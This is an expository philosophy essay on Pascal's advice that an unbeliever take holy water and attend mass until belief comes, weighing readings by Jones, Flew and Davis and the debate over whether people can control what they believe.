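# Pascal's holy-water advice and acquiring belief through practice and immersion

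## What Pascal advised and the problem it was meant to solve

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician and religious writer. He left papers for a planned defence of Christianity, and a selection of them appeared in 1670 as *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The best-known fragment contains Pascal's wager, an argument that a person does better to believe in God than not to, even without proof that God exists. At the end of the fragment, Pascal advises a reader who finds the argument sound but still cannot believe to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief comes. Davis, in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, remarks that the advice, if sound, apparently applies to non-religious beliefs too.

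Bernard Sève, introducing a selection from Pascal's *Pensées (sur la religion)* (2019), notes that Pascal never wrote a book called *Pensées* and that some of the papers are careful prose while others are telegraphic notes. Editors have since arranged them in different orders, so the wager fragment is number 233 for Léon Brunschvicg, 418 for Louis Lafuma and 680 for Philippe Sellier. The fragment is a conversation between a defender of Christianity and an unbeliever. Lafuma's French text has almost no punctuation between the two voices, so translators have had to decide who is speaking.

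### The wager in brief

Pascal starts from ignorance. If God exists, he writes, God is infinitely beyond human understanding, and reason can settle the question neither way. Yet everyone has to live on one assumption or the other, so Pascal compares what each choice would bring. Warman and Efird, in *After Pascal's Wager*, set out the outcomes in a table adapted from the philosopher Alan Hájek, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite amounts of good or harm:

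| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager that God exists | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager that God does not exist | f₂ | f₃ |

Suppose the unbeliever gives God's existence a probability p that is above zero, however small. The expected value of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite. The expected value of wagering against is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. So anyone who ought to maximize expected value ought to wager for God. Van Cleave notes in *Pragmatic arguments and the ethics of belief* that this result holds even if p is one in a hundred billion. Philosophers have raised serious objections to this reasoning, but the advice can be studied without settling them, because Pascal addresses it to someone already convinced by the argument.

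Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, warns against rewriting Pascal in modern equations, because Pascal's work on games of chance lacks the explicit idea of probability as a ratio of favourable to possible cases. Thirouin also insists that the wager is a rule of action, which Pascal brings in only after giving up on proof. Its conclusion is that one should believe, and it does nothing, even indirectly, to advance anyone's knowledge of whether God exists.

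The phrase "should believe" needs defending, because Pascal writes of wagering, and a bet is an action. Warman and Efird take belief to be at least part of what wagering for God involves. The rest of the conversation supports this reading. If Pascal had wanted only churchgoing, the unbeliever could have agreed immediately, and his complaint that he cannot believe would have been irrelevant.

### The dialogue

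By the time he makes that complaint, the unbeliever has already given up several objections. He first grants that Christians may preach a religion without proofs, but blames the people who accept it on those terms. Then he proposes not betting at all, and Pascal answers that the unbeliever is already "embarked". Next he worries that he may be staking too much, and Pascal offers his calculation in response. The unbeliever then gives in and asks only whether there is some way of seeing the cards. Pascal replies that there is, through Scripture "and the rest".

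This does not help him. In the 1995 English edition that Warman and Efird quote, he protests that he is being forced to wager, says "I am so made that I cannot believe," and asks what he is supposed to do.

Pascal concedes the point and says that the man's passions are holding him back. (W. F. Trotter's 1910 translation of the *Pensées* omits this clause, but the French reads "votre impuissance à croire vient de vos passions".) On Davis's reading, Pascal seems to mean by "passions" the emotions and dispositions that attract people to worldly things. Pascal reaches this diagnosis by elimination. The man has just concluded by reason that he should believe, but he still does not, so the obstacle must be something other than his reason.

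Pascal therefore advises the man to weaken his passions rather than pile up proofs of God. He describes unbelief as an illness and sends the man to people who have recovered from it, who were once bound as he is and now stake all they have. They began by behaving in everything as if they believed, with holy water, masses, "etc.," and he should do the same. In Trotter's translation, Pascal writes, "Even this will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness."

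The unbeliever answers that this is what he fears. Pascal asks him what he has to lose. He says the practice leads to belief because it lessens the passions, and he promises that the man will become honest, humble and a sincere friend, and will see in the end that he gave up nothing. In another fragment, number 240 in Jonathan Bennett's translation of Pascal's *Pensées*, Pascal again puts a change in conduct before belief, this time as a challenge. When unbelievers tell him that they would soon give up pleasure if they had faith, he replies that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure. He cannot test their claim because he cannot give them faith, but they can test his by giving up pleasure.

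Readers differ over how much sympathy the unbeliever deserves. Thirouin sees bad faith in a man who dismisses an argument he has lost. Davis thinks of a student he calls Peter, a minister's son who half envied his parents' faith and asked how to make himself believe. Long conversations did not resolve Peter's doubts. The advice could suit either man, since argument has failed to persuade both. But Peter's case makes it harder to accept that attachment to worldly things is always the obstacle to belief.

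Davis also restates the advice as a general claim. He takes Pascal to hold that a person can bring herself to believe a proposition if four conditions all hold: reason cannot discover whether the proposition is true, she strongly wants to believe it, she understands that believing it is in her interest, and she acts as if she believed it. On this account, nobody simply decides to believe. The process might take months or years, and Davis would be surprised if attending mass once were enough.

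### The word "abêtira"

Pascal says the practice "vous fera croire et vous abêtira", and the last verb has troubled translators. It comes from *bête*, a beast, and ordinarily means to make someone stupid. Trotter's "deaden your acuteness" expresses the loss of intelligence more politely. The 1995 edition has "make you more docile", which describes a change in temper rather than intellect. Bennett writes "make you stupid", but wonders in a note whether Pascal can really have meant it. The note also quotes another translator, Roger Ariew, who renders the phrase as "This will make you believe naturally and mechanically." Ariew argues that a human being is in part a beast or a machine and needs to let that part do its work. Bennett welcomes this reading as a way out of an embarrassment, but notes that dictionaries do not agree on giving the verb that meaning.

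Davis further softens the phrase "deaden your acuteness" by saying that the practice will deaden the acuteness of one's *doubts*. Pascal doesn't mention doubts there, and the addition matters because blunting a doubt about one question is a much smaller change than blunting the mind that raises doubts about every question.

Other fragments can support either side. Pascal writes that man is neither angel nor beast, and that whoever tries to play the angel ends up playing the beast. That fits Ariew's view that the animal part is part of what people are. A course note from the University of Hong Kong connects the advice with Pascal's suspicion of reason, and mentions that his line about the heart having its reasons was written upside down on the same sheet as the wager. But Pascal also says that all human dignity lies in thought and urges his readers to work at thinking well, so he is unlikely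 to have chosen *abêtira* carelessly.

The unbeliever's own reaction may be the best guide to the translation. His fear makes more sense if the practice will dull his judgment than if it will only make him docile, so the blunter translations fit the conversation better. Pascal replies by asking what he has to lose, without telling him that he is mistaken. Later critics, who see the advice as a recipe for self-deception, have not found this answer reassuring.

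### What the unbeliever has and what he lacks

The later distinction between belief and credence helps to explain what is missing. To *believe* a proposition is to take it to be true, not merely to wish it were true or act as if it were. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A woman who looks at a grey sky may have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain, and pack an umbrella, without believing that it will rain. If a friend asks, she says that she doesn't know. The wager argument requires only that Pascal's unbeliever have a credence above zero that God exists, but he needs to end up believing it.

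*Acceptance* is the choice to treat a proposition as true in action and speech, which a person can do without believing it. A doctor who thinks a patient's chest pain is probably harmless may still treat it as a heart attack until the tests come back. Warman and Efird take the distinction from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Patrick Maher. Maher holds that accepting a hypothesis in which one has little confidence can be rational, provided that accepting it does enough good if it is true and little enough harm if it is false. This reasoning is similar to the wager. Maher also ties acceptance to sincere assertion, with no intention to mislead, so a man who merely goes through the motions at mass may not have reached even acceptance.

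Warman and Efird use an invented character, Sally, to illustrate how acceptance can lead to belief. She finds the evidence about God inconclusive, reads the *Pensées* and decides that she ought to believe. At first she only accepts that God exists. She joins a community of believers and acts as they do. Over time she comes to gather and weigh evidence as they do, and belief then arises naturally. The historian of philosophy Daniel Garber calls this kind of practice a *regimen*, a word that suits Pascal's talk of illness and cure.

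The remaining distinction is between epistemic and practical reasons. An *epistemic reason* bears on whether a proposition is true. A *practical reason* bears on whether believing it would be good or useful, whether or not it is true. Van Cleave says that he would very much like there to be $100 in his pocket but cannot make himself believe that there is. The pleasure of feeling rich gives him only a practical reason to believe it, whereas remembering a stop at the cash machine would give him an epistemic one. Davis imagines a stronger incentive. A millionaire with an infallible lie detector offers him a million dollars if he can believe that a twenty-foot rhinoceros with pink polka dots is hidden in the college gymnasium. Davis suspects that he could not do it however hard he tried. He adds that the case is no threat to Pascal, because anyone can find out that there is no such animal, whereas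 Pascal's advice concerns a question that reason leaves open.

The wager gives a practical reason to believe, not an epistemic one, which casts some doubt on Pascal's diagnosis. He blamed the passions because reason already directed the man to believe. But reason had shown only that believing was to his advantage. Someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced can accept that and stay undecided without any passion getting in the way. Davis expects the "Bertrand Russells of this world" to blame a lack of evidence, but sets that explanation aside as inconsistent with the question being beyond reason. The two are consistent, because if reason cannot settle whether God exists, an unbeliever has an ordinary reason to believe neither answer. Pascal could still be right that the practice produces belief, even if he was wrong about what had been preventing it.

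Much of the practice looks familiar outside religion. Davis adds to Pascal's examples several things a would-be believer could do: mix regularly with believers, commit himself in public, talk at length with intelligent defenders of the view, read its great authors, look for evidence in its favour, and never question its central claims. A sensible person would read the best authors and talk to the ablest defenders before judging any view, but someone who never questions its central claims is not inquiring into it.

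Suppose someone today doesn't know whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and joins a weekly reading group run by people who think it does, to find out whether they are right. Unlike Pascal's unbeliever, she has not chosen her conclusion in advance, and the group may well have evidence she would not have found alone. But she too will spend months among people who hold the view, reading what they read and doing some of what they do. Pascal told his reader that practice would bring belief by weakening the passions, and practice might weaken them whether or not God exists. If she ends up convinced, would she have been convinced even if the group were wrong?

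## How Pascal thought practice produces belief

Whether practice could lead someone to a false belief as easily as to a true one depends on how it produces belief. Pascal discusses this in only a few sentences of the wager fragment. His other notes say more, but he never combined them into a single account, and they do not all support the same one. Jones (1998), in *Religious Conversion, Self-Deception, and Pascal’s Wager*, compares two interpretations. In the first, habit produces belief without help from evidence. In the second, which Jones defends, practice prepares a person for God's grace, which makes the existing evidence convincing.

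### Passions and attention

In fragment 539 (Lafuma's numbering), Pascal calls the will one of the chief organs of belief. He means that it directs attention, not that people can believe whatever they choose. Things look true or false depending on the side from which a person views them. The will turns the mind away from the sides it dislikes, and the mind judges by what it sees. For example, a landlord who wants to think his building is safe might read an old inspection certificate and never check the wiring. He would then infer from the certificate, reasonably enough, that the building is safe, without deciding to believe it.

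Passions can affect belief in this way because they make some truths unwelcome. Pascal applies this point beyond religion, observing that self-interest blinds people painlessly and that people who cannot bear their own faults come to hate the truth about them. Christianity, as he understands it, is unwelcome in this way because it teaches that human nature is corrupt. An unbeliever who loves luxury and glory therefore has a motive to avoid looking closely at the evidence for Christianity.

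In fragment 119 Pascal says he would like to lead people to want the truth and to be free of passions, ready to follow truth wherever they find it. He wants them to hate their greed, so that it doesn't blind them when they choose or hold them back afterwards. The unbeliever in the wager has already chosen, so his passions must be holding him back.

Not every unbeliever fits this description. In fragment 427 Pascal has only compassion for people who sincerely lament their doubt and do all they can to escape it, and he is angry at those who never look into the question. Elsewhere he calls people who seek God without having found him unhappy but reasonable. In one passage of the *Pensées*, such a seeker says he sees too much in nature to deny God and too little to be sure. *Pascal's Wager Today* (2014), an essay on what the wager offers modern agnostics, stresses this compassion but also treats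 unbelief as a possible failure of desire and imagination. The man in the wager is asking for help, so if people can seek sincerely and reasonably and still not believe, Pascal needs a further reason to blame this man's unbelief on his passions.

### Habit and the automaton

Weakening the passions removes an obstacle to belief, but habit seems to supply some of the belief itself. In fragment 821, Pascal writes that people are automata (self-moving machines) as much as minds, and that proofs convince only the mind. Habit, in the translation Jones quotes, "inclines the automaton, which leads the mind unconsciously along with it." Pascal points out that nobody has proved that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet people believe hardly anything more firmly.

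Jones compares this with the theory of David Hume, who explained such beliefs by repeated experience. Jones takes Pascal to claim instead that repeated *behaviour* produces belief. The sunrise is a poor example of that, because nobody performs exercises to believe in it. It shows that people believe firmly without proof, but gives no reason to expect that kneeling will produce belief in God. Pascal comes closer with his other examples, in which custom makes people Christians, Muslims, pagans, artisans and soldiers.

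Pascal also explains why someone who already has good reasons still needs habit. Reason works slowly and must keep many principles in view, so he says it falls asleep or wanders off. He complains elsewhere that metaphysical proofs of God convince people only while they are following them, and that an hour later they fear they have made a mistake. In his view, the mind needs to see its reasons only once in a lifetime, but custom has to train the automaton and keep it from leaning the other way. Similarly, a nervous passenger may be convinced by statistics that flying is safe but still grip the armrest until she has flown twenty times.

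The passenger knew the statistics before she formed the habit, and Pascal describes the same order in fragment 821. He says that once the mind has seen where the truth is, people must turn to custom to hold on to a belief that keeps slipping away. The unbeliever in the wager has not yet seen where the truth is, since he has concluded only that believing is in his interest. Pascal's main argument in the fragment is therefore about keeping a belief, and his only point about acquiring one is the remark that custom makes so many Christians.

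That remark also raises a difficulty, since custom makes people Muslims and pagans too. In another note Pascal finds it pitiful that so many Muslims, heretics and unbelievers follow their fathers only because they were each taught that their own way was best. If people come to believe whatever they have practised, then churchgoers coming to believe in Christianity is no evidence that it is true.

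### Evidence and grace

In fragment 808 Pascal names three ways to believe: reason, custom and inspiration. He tells the reader to open her mind to the proofs and confirm them by custom, but also to offer herself humbly to inspiration, which alone has a "true and saving effect." *Inspiration* and *grace* are his words for God's action on a person. He belonged to the Jansenists, a Catholic movement that took an especially dark view of original sin. They held that nobody could earn grace or oblige God to grant it, but Jones explains that they generally thought a person could remove some of the obstacles to it.

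The proofs Pascal has in mind are mainly miracles and fulfilled prophecies. He argues, for example, that the Jews preserved the books that foretold a Messiah although most of them rejected Jesus, so nobody can suspect them of tampering with the prophecies to help the Christians. In fragment 835 he says that the evidence for Christianity is not absolutely convincing, but that nobody can call it unreasonable to believe, because the evidence is at least as strong as the evidence against it. Since reason does not direct people to turn away from Christianity, he infers that those who do so act out of greed and malice, and that those who follow it are led by grace.

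Fragment 835 weighs evidence that the wager leaves aside, so the two need not conflict. When Pascal says in the wager that reason can settle nothing, he is speaking only "according to our natural lights", which means without the help of revelation, and he refers the unbeliever to Scripture for the rest. Jones also points out that much of the *Pensées*, perhaps most of it, deals with prophecies and miracles, which would be strange if Pascal thought evidence irrelevant.

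### Habit without evidence

The philosopher Antony Flew thought the advice recommended brainwashing. In a passage Jones quotes, Flew says that Pascal's argument persuades the reader it would be "madly imprudent not to brainwash yourself into conviction." Jones calls this the *arational* interpretation, meaning that reasons play no part. On this reading, praying brings about belief in the one who is supposed to hear the prayer, and fiery sermons frighten people into believing in what they fear. Jones suggests that something similar happens when people talk to their houseplants and come to think the plants understand.

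Several fragments support this interpretation, including the wager, where Pascal recommends holy water and uses the word *abêtira*. In fragment 419 he says that someone who grows accustomed to the faith believes it and believes nothing else. In fragment 821 he says that the automaton pulls the mind along.

Jones accepts that the wager fragment can be read this way, but objects that this reading leaves out reason and grace. Fragment 944 is perhaps the best evidence for the objection. Pascal says there that to obtain anything from God a person must kneel and pray with her lips, but that to expect anything from these outward acts is superstition. He could hardly have said this if he thought that taking holy water was enough to produce belief. Even the wager fragment ends with prayer, as Pascal tells the reader that he knelt before and after writing his arguments and asked God to bring the reader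 to submit as he had.

### Practice as preparation for grace

Jones's own account depends on the difference between appreciating evidence and being convinced by it. Two jurors can agree on everything that counts against a defendant, yet only one may be sure he did it. Pascal's educated unbeliever is like the doubtful juror. She can see that a fulfilled prophecy would be evidence for Christianity, and may even think the evidence respectable, without believing.

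Jones describes her conversion in four stages:

1. The wager makes her want to believe.
2. She goes to church.
3. She comes to appreciate the evidence for the articles of faith, which include the incarnation and the resurrection as well as God's existence.
4. God's grace converts her.

In the last stage God changes how the evidence she already has affects her, without giving her new information. Jones supports this with a line from Psalm 119 that Pascal liked to repeat, which asks God to incline the heart to his testimonies. Jones also finds similar views in Richard Hooker, a sixteenth-century English theologian, and in Montaigne, who compared human arguments to barren matter that gets its shape and value from grace. Pascal himself says in fragment 7 that God puts faith into the heart and that proof is often the instrument.

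Pascal's plans for his book also fit this account. In fragment 11 he plans a letter urging the reader to search for God, followed by one on removing obstacles, "which is the argument of the machine". Bennett thinks that *the machine* is usually a coded reference to the wager. If so, Pascal planned to use the wager to clear the way for a search. Jones also sees a parallel in Pascal's own life, in the intense religious experience he had in November 1654 after a day of prayer and meditation. But someone who spends a day in prayer presumably believes in God already, so the episode is weak evidence of how practice would affect an unbeliever.

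Jones explains more of the *Pensées* than Flew does, but goes too far in saying that churchgoing will not itself bring about belief. In fragment 808, Pascal writes that Christianity does not count people who believe without inspiration as its true children, which implies that such people exist. He says elsewhere that many people believe out of superstition. He also tells the unbeliever that the practice will make him believe "naturally", an odd word for something that only God can do. Pascal may have thought that habit could produce an ordinary belief and that only grace could turn it into a faith that saves. If so, Flew describes a process that Pascal thought possible, but mistakes it for the whole of conversion.

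### Sobering up or hypnosis

Pascal's practice might only remove a bias, or it might install a belief. If it only removes a bias, it resembles sobering up. Suppose a judge reads a contract after three glasses of wine and finds for the buyer. When she rereads it sober, whether she changes her mind depends on the contract's terms. Practice that works this way should not make a careful reader believe something contrary to the evidence. A hypnotist could also change the judge's mind, but her new opinion would depend on what the hypnotist wanted. Similarly, if Pascal's practice installs a belief, the result depends on which church the person attends.

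In a short note on wine, Pascal says that a man cannot find the truth if he has too much or none at all. He does not apply this to the passions, but it suggests an objection to weakening them through practice. A man who is fond of his money has a good reason to question a preacher who asks for it, and a woman who values her independence will look hard at any doctrine that would require her to give it up. Such people may be biased, but their attachments also keep them critical. Pascal could fairly reply that they examine only the claims they dislike, but the remedy would be to examine welcome claims just as hard. A practice that makes people *bête* seems more likely to stop them examining either kind.

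The practice does not leave a person free of passion either. Fragment 821 ends with the advice to surround faith with feeling, because otherwise it will always waver. The wager has also given the unbeliever a strong new desire for an infinite reward. By the reasoning of fragment 539, a man who wants Christianity to be true will look at the evidence in its favour and away from the rest. Jones similarly observes that the will comes closest to controlling belief when it leads people to look for evidence in some places and ignore it in others. So the theory that explains why a lover of luxury would miss the truth about God also predicts that a man hoping for heaven would miss the truth if there were no God. Pascal might answer that people are made to love God, so this love does not distort their judgment, but the unbeliever cannot rely on that answer until he believes.

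Pascal recommends two different things, giving up pleasure and going to mass. Someone could do the first without the second by living plainly for a year and then reading the proofs of Christianity alongside the best replies to them. If she came to believe, the removal of a bias would be a plausible explanation. Belief after a year of masses would be much harder to explain, because she would have spent the year repeating the doctrines among people who accept them. We would expect her to believe whether the practice had removed a bias or instilled the doctrines.

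The bias-removal account works only if the evidence favours Christianity, just as sobering up would lead the judge to find for the buyer only if the contract favoured the buyer. In fragment 835, Pascal claims only that the evidence for Christianity is at least as strong as the evidence against it. If the two are equal, a reader with no passions should remain undecided, and she would need something else to bring her to belief. If the evidence for Christianity is stronger, most of its strength must come from the prophecies and miracles. A reader who thinks the prophecies too vague to count as predictions, or suspects that the Gospel writers shaped their stories to match them, could lose every worldly attachment and still not believe.

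Pascal would not have had to treat her case as evidence against his theory. He holds that God has left enough light for the chosen and enough obscurity to blind everyone else, and the Jansenists taught that nobody can oblige God to give grace. If she believes after a year of practice, Pascal can say that grace has come, and if she doesn't, he can say that it has not, or that she still has passions to overcome. His position is consistent, but no outcome of the practice could show that he was wrong about how it works.

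### The mechanism without grace

A reader who does not accept grace can still accept the claims that people avoid looking at what they would rather not find and that habit steadies a belief for which a person already has good reasons, as it did for the nervous passenger. Neither claim depends on God. Pascal's examples do not settle whether acting on a view can also produce belief in it, which is a question for experiments.

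The last step of conversion is harder to keep without grace. Jones is right that people can appreciate evidence without being convinced by it, but on his account grace finally convinces them. Without it, something else must explain why a woman who has attended church for a year now finds the prophecies persuasive. She may have learned new facts about them or lost a prejudice that kept her from taking them seriously, and either would be a respectable reason for changing her mind. But she may also have grown used to hearing people treat the prophecies as proof, become fond of those people, or, like Warman and Efird's Sally, begun to weigh evidence as they do. Familiarity and affection would have persuaded her just as well if the prophecies had never come true.

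A convert may not be able to tell whether grace or habit converted her. Jones argues that conversion by grace involves no self-deception because the convert can say openly that God showed her the force of the evidence. Jones also says that when habit alone converts someone, the cause is hidden from her. Someone converted by habit could therefore sincerely give the same account, so the account does not show that grace was responsible.

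In fragment 505, Pascal offers a test of belief that needs no theology. He says that nobody should believe a thing merely because she has heard it, and that she should first put herself in the position of someone who never has. The constant voice of her own reason should persuade her, he says, and not the voices of others. A newcomer to a church can do this fairly easily. It will be harder after a year of masses, and someone so used to the faith that she "believes nothing else" may be unable to do it.

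## How much control people have over what they believe

When the unbeliever says that he cannot believe, Pascal tells him to go to mass. The advice assumes that people lack what philosophers call *direct control* over their beliefs, the ability to believe something just by deciding to. It also assumes that they have *indirect control*, the ability to bring themselves to believe something by doing other things first. The more indirect control people have, the more easily they could use it to acquire a false belief.

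Pascal has persuaded Sally, an agnostic in Warman and Efird, that she ought to believe. Suppose a Catholic parish stands at the end of her street, and she wonders whether she has to join it or could simply decide to believe tonight.

### Deciding to believe

*Doxastic voluntarism* is the thesis that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control, which philosophers usually understand as direct control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives picturing a pink elephant as an example of direct control, since most people can do it immediately, without doing anything else to bring it about. Most contemporary philosophers deny that anyone can form a belief this way.

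In 1988, the philosopher William Alston argued that people cannot believe something just by deciding to. He asked readers whether they could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500 million and they cared more about the money than about the truth. Alston was sure that he could not, and doubted that any human being could.

A bribe tests whether belief is voluntary only if it works as an inducement and produces the belief directly. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, imagines threatening to kick a man on both shins unless he believes that Bennett is capable of making threats. The man may well believe it at once, but only because the threat is good evidence. Bennett also sets aside bribes that get someone to visit a hypnotist or follow Pascal's advice, because these induce her to do something else, which then produces the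 belief. The remaining question is whether a reward could make a person believe something as directly as it could make her raise her arm.

Alston's example is easy because everybody knows that the United States is independent, but Sally's question is open. Philosophers disagreed long before Alston about whether people can choose what to believe on open questions. Thomas Aquinas held that when the evidence does not settle a matter, the will can choose which side the mind assents to. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English Dominican, replied that anyone who honestly examines himself will find that he cannot do this. Alston agrees with Holcot. He thinks that people who seem to choose a belief in such cases either had no real choice or accepted the proposition without believing it.

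Holcot and Alston's claim that people cannot believe at will sounds right for Sally. She can announce tonight that God exists, and kneel, but she may still go to bed as unsure as before. However, the argument rests on introspection, and people do not all report the same thing. Descartes, for example, claimed that he could give or withhold assent to anything not completely certain. Even if Holcot and Alston describe everyone correctly, they show only that human beings happen to lack this power.

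### Williams and the aim of belief

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1970) that, because of what a belief is, nobody could even coherently imagine a person who believed at will. People cannot blush at will either, but it is easy to imagine someone who could.

*Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) quotes at length Williams's argument against the possibility of believing at will. It starts from the idea that beliefs "aim at truth", meaning that to believe something is to take it to be true. If Sally could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether it was true or not. Suppose she uses this power tonight to believe in God. Tomorrow she would have to regard her new state as a view of how things are, while knowing that she had produced it without regard to whether it was true. Williams says she could not do both in full consciousness, so she could never know, of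 any belief she had, that she had acquired it at will. But anyone with this power would know she had it, and Sally could hardly know that if she had to deny every use of it. Williams concludes that nobody could have the power.

Bennett answers Williams with an imaginary people, the Credamites. Now and then a Credamite thinks it would be good to believe something and wills himself to believe it. He can do this only when he already has some evidence for the belief, and he immediately forgets how he came to hold it. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, though he never remembers doing it for a belief he still holds. Bennett does not think such people are possible. He claims only that Williams has not explained why they are impossible, and he admits he could not find an explanation himself.

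Bennett's other objection, which bears directly on Pascal, is that Williams's argument rules out too much. The argument applies even to beliefs that are not acquired instantly. If Sally could not keep a belief that she knew she had willed without regard to truth, she could not keep one that she knew she owed to a hypnotist or to a year of masses. Yet Williams accepted that hypnosis could give people beliefs.

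Part of Williams's argument survives in a more modest claim by the philosopher Barbara Winters. She argues that nobody can think both that she holds a certain belief and that it began, and persists, in a way unconnected with its truth. Sally, for example, could not say, "I believe in God, and the only reason I do is that I like the singing." She would have to believe that something better now supports her faith, and she could easily come to believe this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* describes critics of Williams who suggest that someone might acquire a belief for practical reasons and then see the evidence differently, so that her earlier doubt looks to her like blindness. Sally would then meet Winters's condition, even if the evidence was poor and she had only come to think it good.

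### Answering a question or managing one's mind

Hieronymi agrees with Williams that believing at will is impossible, but offers a different explanation. She distinguishes two ways people control their beliefs.

*Evaluative control* is the control people have over their beliefs by making up their minds about what is true. Someone who expects a forty-five-minute drive to the airport, and then learns that she must leave at rush hour, reconsiders and comes to expect a longer drive. She does not have to do anything further to change her belief, because answering the question of how long the drive will take is the same thing as having a belief about it. Someone who decides to change her shoes, by contrast, still has to take them off and put on another pair.

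*Managerial control* is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups. They act on the object until it is as they want it. People can treat their own beliefs this way too. Hieronymi imagines someone who cannot sleep because her friends are driving home through a storm. She wants to believe that they are safe, so she telephones them. Her wish for sleep gives her a good reason to call, but only hearing them answer gives her a reason to believe that they are safe.

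People cannot believe at will because a reason can show that a belief would be good to have without bearing on whether it is true. Hieronymi supposes that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that you are a terrible liar. This gives you an excellent reason to believe him innocent. But if the reason convinces you, you end up believing that it would be useful to think him innocent, and perhaps intending to do something about it, while still having no view on whether he did it. Similarly, when Pascal's wager convinces Sally, she concludes that she should believe in God, but she hasn't answered the question whether God exists, as she would have to do to believe in God.

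So if Sally wants to believe for the sake of the reward, she has to do it managerially, by acting on her own mind. It makes no difference how quickly she does it. A cook who has to chop vegetables and heat oil makes dinner just as voluntarily as one who could produce it by snapping her fingers, and a Credamite who instantly installs a belief is still acting on his own mind.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya objected that this reasoning would also show that nobody can form an intention at will. Hieronymi accepts that conclusion. A general might see that an intention to retaliate would deter an attack, and still be unable to form it because she sees no good reason to retaliate. If that is right, beliefs are less unusual than they seemed, because intentions can't be formed at will either.

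Hieronymi's argument is stronger than Williams's because it does not rely on what the believer remembers or knows about herself. But it rules out only believing directly for practical reasons, which does not establish that belief is involuntary. Someone who thinks control over belief consists in something else can accept every step.

### When the evidence seems to leave a choice

Blake Roeber defends direct control over belief in one kind of case. From far away, a road sign is a blur, and you should have no opinion about what it says. Once you have walked to within two feet of it, you should believe that it says "Exit 15". The evidence improves gradually as you approach, so Roeber thinks there is a point at which it supports believing and withholding belief equally well. At that point, he argues, you can do either, and which one you do is up to you.

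The philosopher Kurt Sylvan doubts that evidence is ever balanced in this way. Roeber replies that even if Sylvan is right, the chosen belief would only be irrational, not impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be enough for the believer to think her evidence permits both attitudes, even if it doesn't.

Carl Ginet gives a more everyday example. A woman fifty miles into a drive wonders whether she locked her front door. She vaguely remembers doing so, and decides to believe that she did rather than turn back. Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, doubts that this is belief, since the woman may only have decided to act as if the door were locked. One way to find out would be to have a neighbour text her offering to check. If she replies that there is no need, perhaps she believes the door is locked, but if she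 accepts the offer, she doesn't.

If Roeber is right, people have direct control over some beliefs, but that control may not help Sally. Her evidence makes God's existence about as probable as not, whereas Roeber's cases need a balance between *believing* and *withholding*. The traveller halfway to the sign already has fairly good evidence that it says "Exit 15". Sally's evidence is more like the traveller's when the sign is still a blur, and the natural response to it is to have no opinion. Someone who already found Christianity quite likely might be able to choose to believe it, but Pascal's unbeliever does not find it likely enough.

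Matthias Steup borrows a different approach from the debate about free will. *Compatibilists* hold that an action can be free even if prior causes made it inevitable, provided it came about in the right way, for instance as a response to reasons. Steup argues that most beliefs meet the same standard. A juror who weighs the testimony and concludes that the defendant is guilty has decided what to believe, even if the testimony left her no alternative. Steup calls it "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to epistemic reasons does not.

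Sharon Ryan uses a similar comparison against the bribe argument. She imagines driving past a mother and child and asking herself whether to run them over. She could not do it for a million dollars, yet she drives on freely. So her belief about the sky's color may be free even though no bribe could make her believe that the sky is green.

Odoj thinks the comparison between belief and action fails because people can knowingly act against very strong reasons, as smokers do, but cannot knowingly believe against what they take to be strong evidence. Steup could answer that this only makes people more rational in belief than in action, and that being more rational doesn't make anyone less free. The disagreement is partly about whether freedom requires the ability to be irrational on purpose.

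Even if Steup is right, his argument does not help Pascal. It would mean that Sally already controls her opinion about God and exercises that control by staying undecided, because that is how she responds to her evidence. This might justify holding her responsible for her view, but it would not give her a way to believe in God because she wants to.

### Changing a belief by doing something else

Few dispute that people can control some of their beliefs indirectly. In an example from Richard Feldman, a man can control his belief about whether the lights in his office are on by flipping the switch. He changes the fact, sees the result, and believes accordingly. He can be almost sure beforehand which belief he will form.

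People can acquire a belief by making it true only if it concerns a fact they can change. Sally can bring herself to believe that she is a member of the parish by filling in a form, but she cannot make God exist. A few facts depend on belief itself. Rik Peels imagines a scientist who reads minds perfectly and promises you ten dollars if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive ten dollars. Believing this makes it true, so Peels thinks that you could believe it at will. Belief in God is not like this either, because God's existence does not depend on what Sally thinks.

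People also change their beliefs by looking things up. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a friend tells you that Paul David Hewson is a hugely popular singer. You don't recognize the name, so you do some research, find that it is the legal name of U2's lead singer, and agree. You chose to do the research, but you had no control over what it would show. If you had found that Hewson wasn't a singer, you would have concluded that your friend was wrong.

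Alston sorted the ways of controlling something into four grades. The descriptions and examples below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Kind of control | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic voluntary control | It happens as soon as a person decides on it | Picturing a pink elephant |
| Non-basic immediate control | One uninterrupted act brings it about, if the world cooperates | Opening a door; turning on a light; opening a book to learn the first word on page 3 |
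| Long-range voluntary control | A person works towards it over time, with other activities in between | Learning an instrument; getting fit for a marathon; lowering one's blood pressure |
| Indirect influence | What a person does affects her beliefs, but does not reliably give her a belief she has chosen | Spending time with relatives who have different politics; becoming more open-minded |

Alston denied that people have either kind of immediate control over their beliefs. Feldman's light-switch example seems to be an exception, though Feldman treats it as a rare one. Alston also denied that people have *reliable* long-range control over their beliefs, but he was more hopeful that they can influence them.

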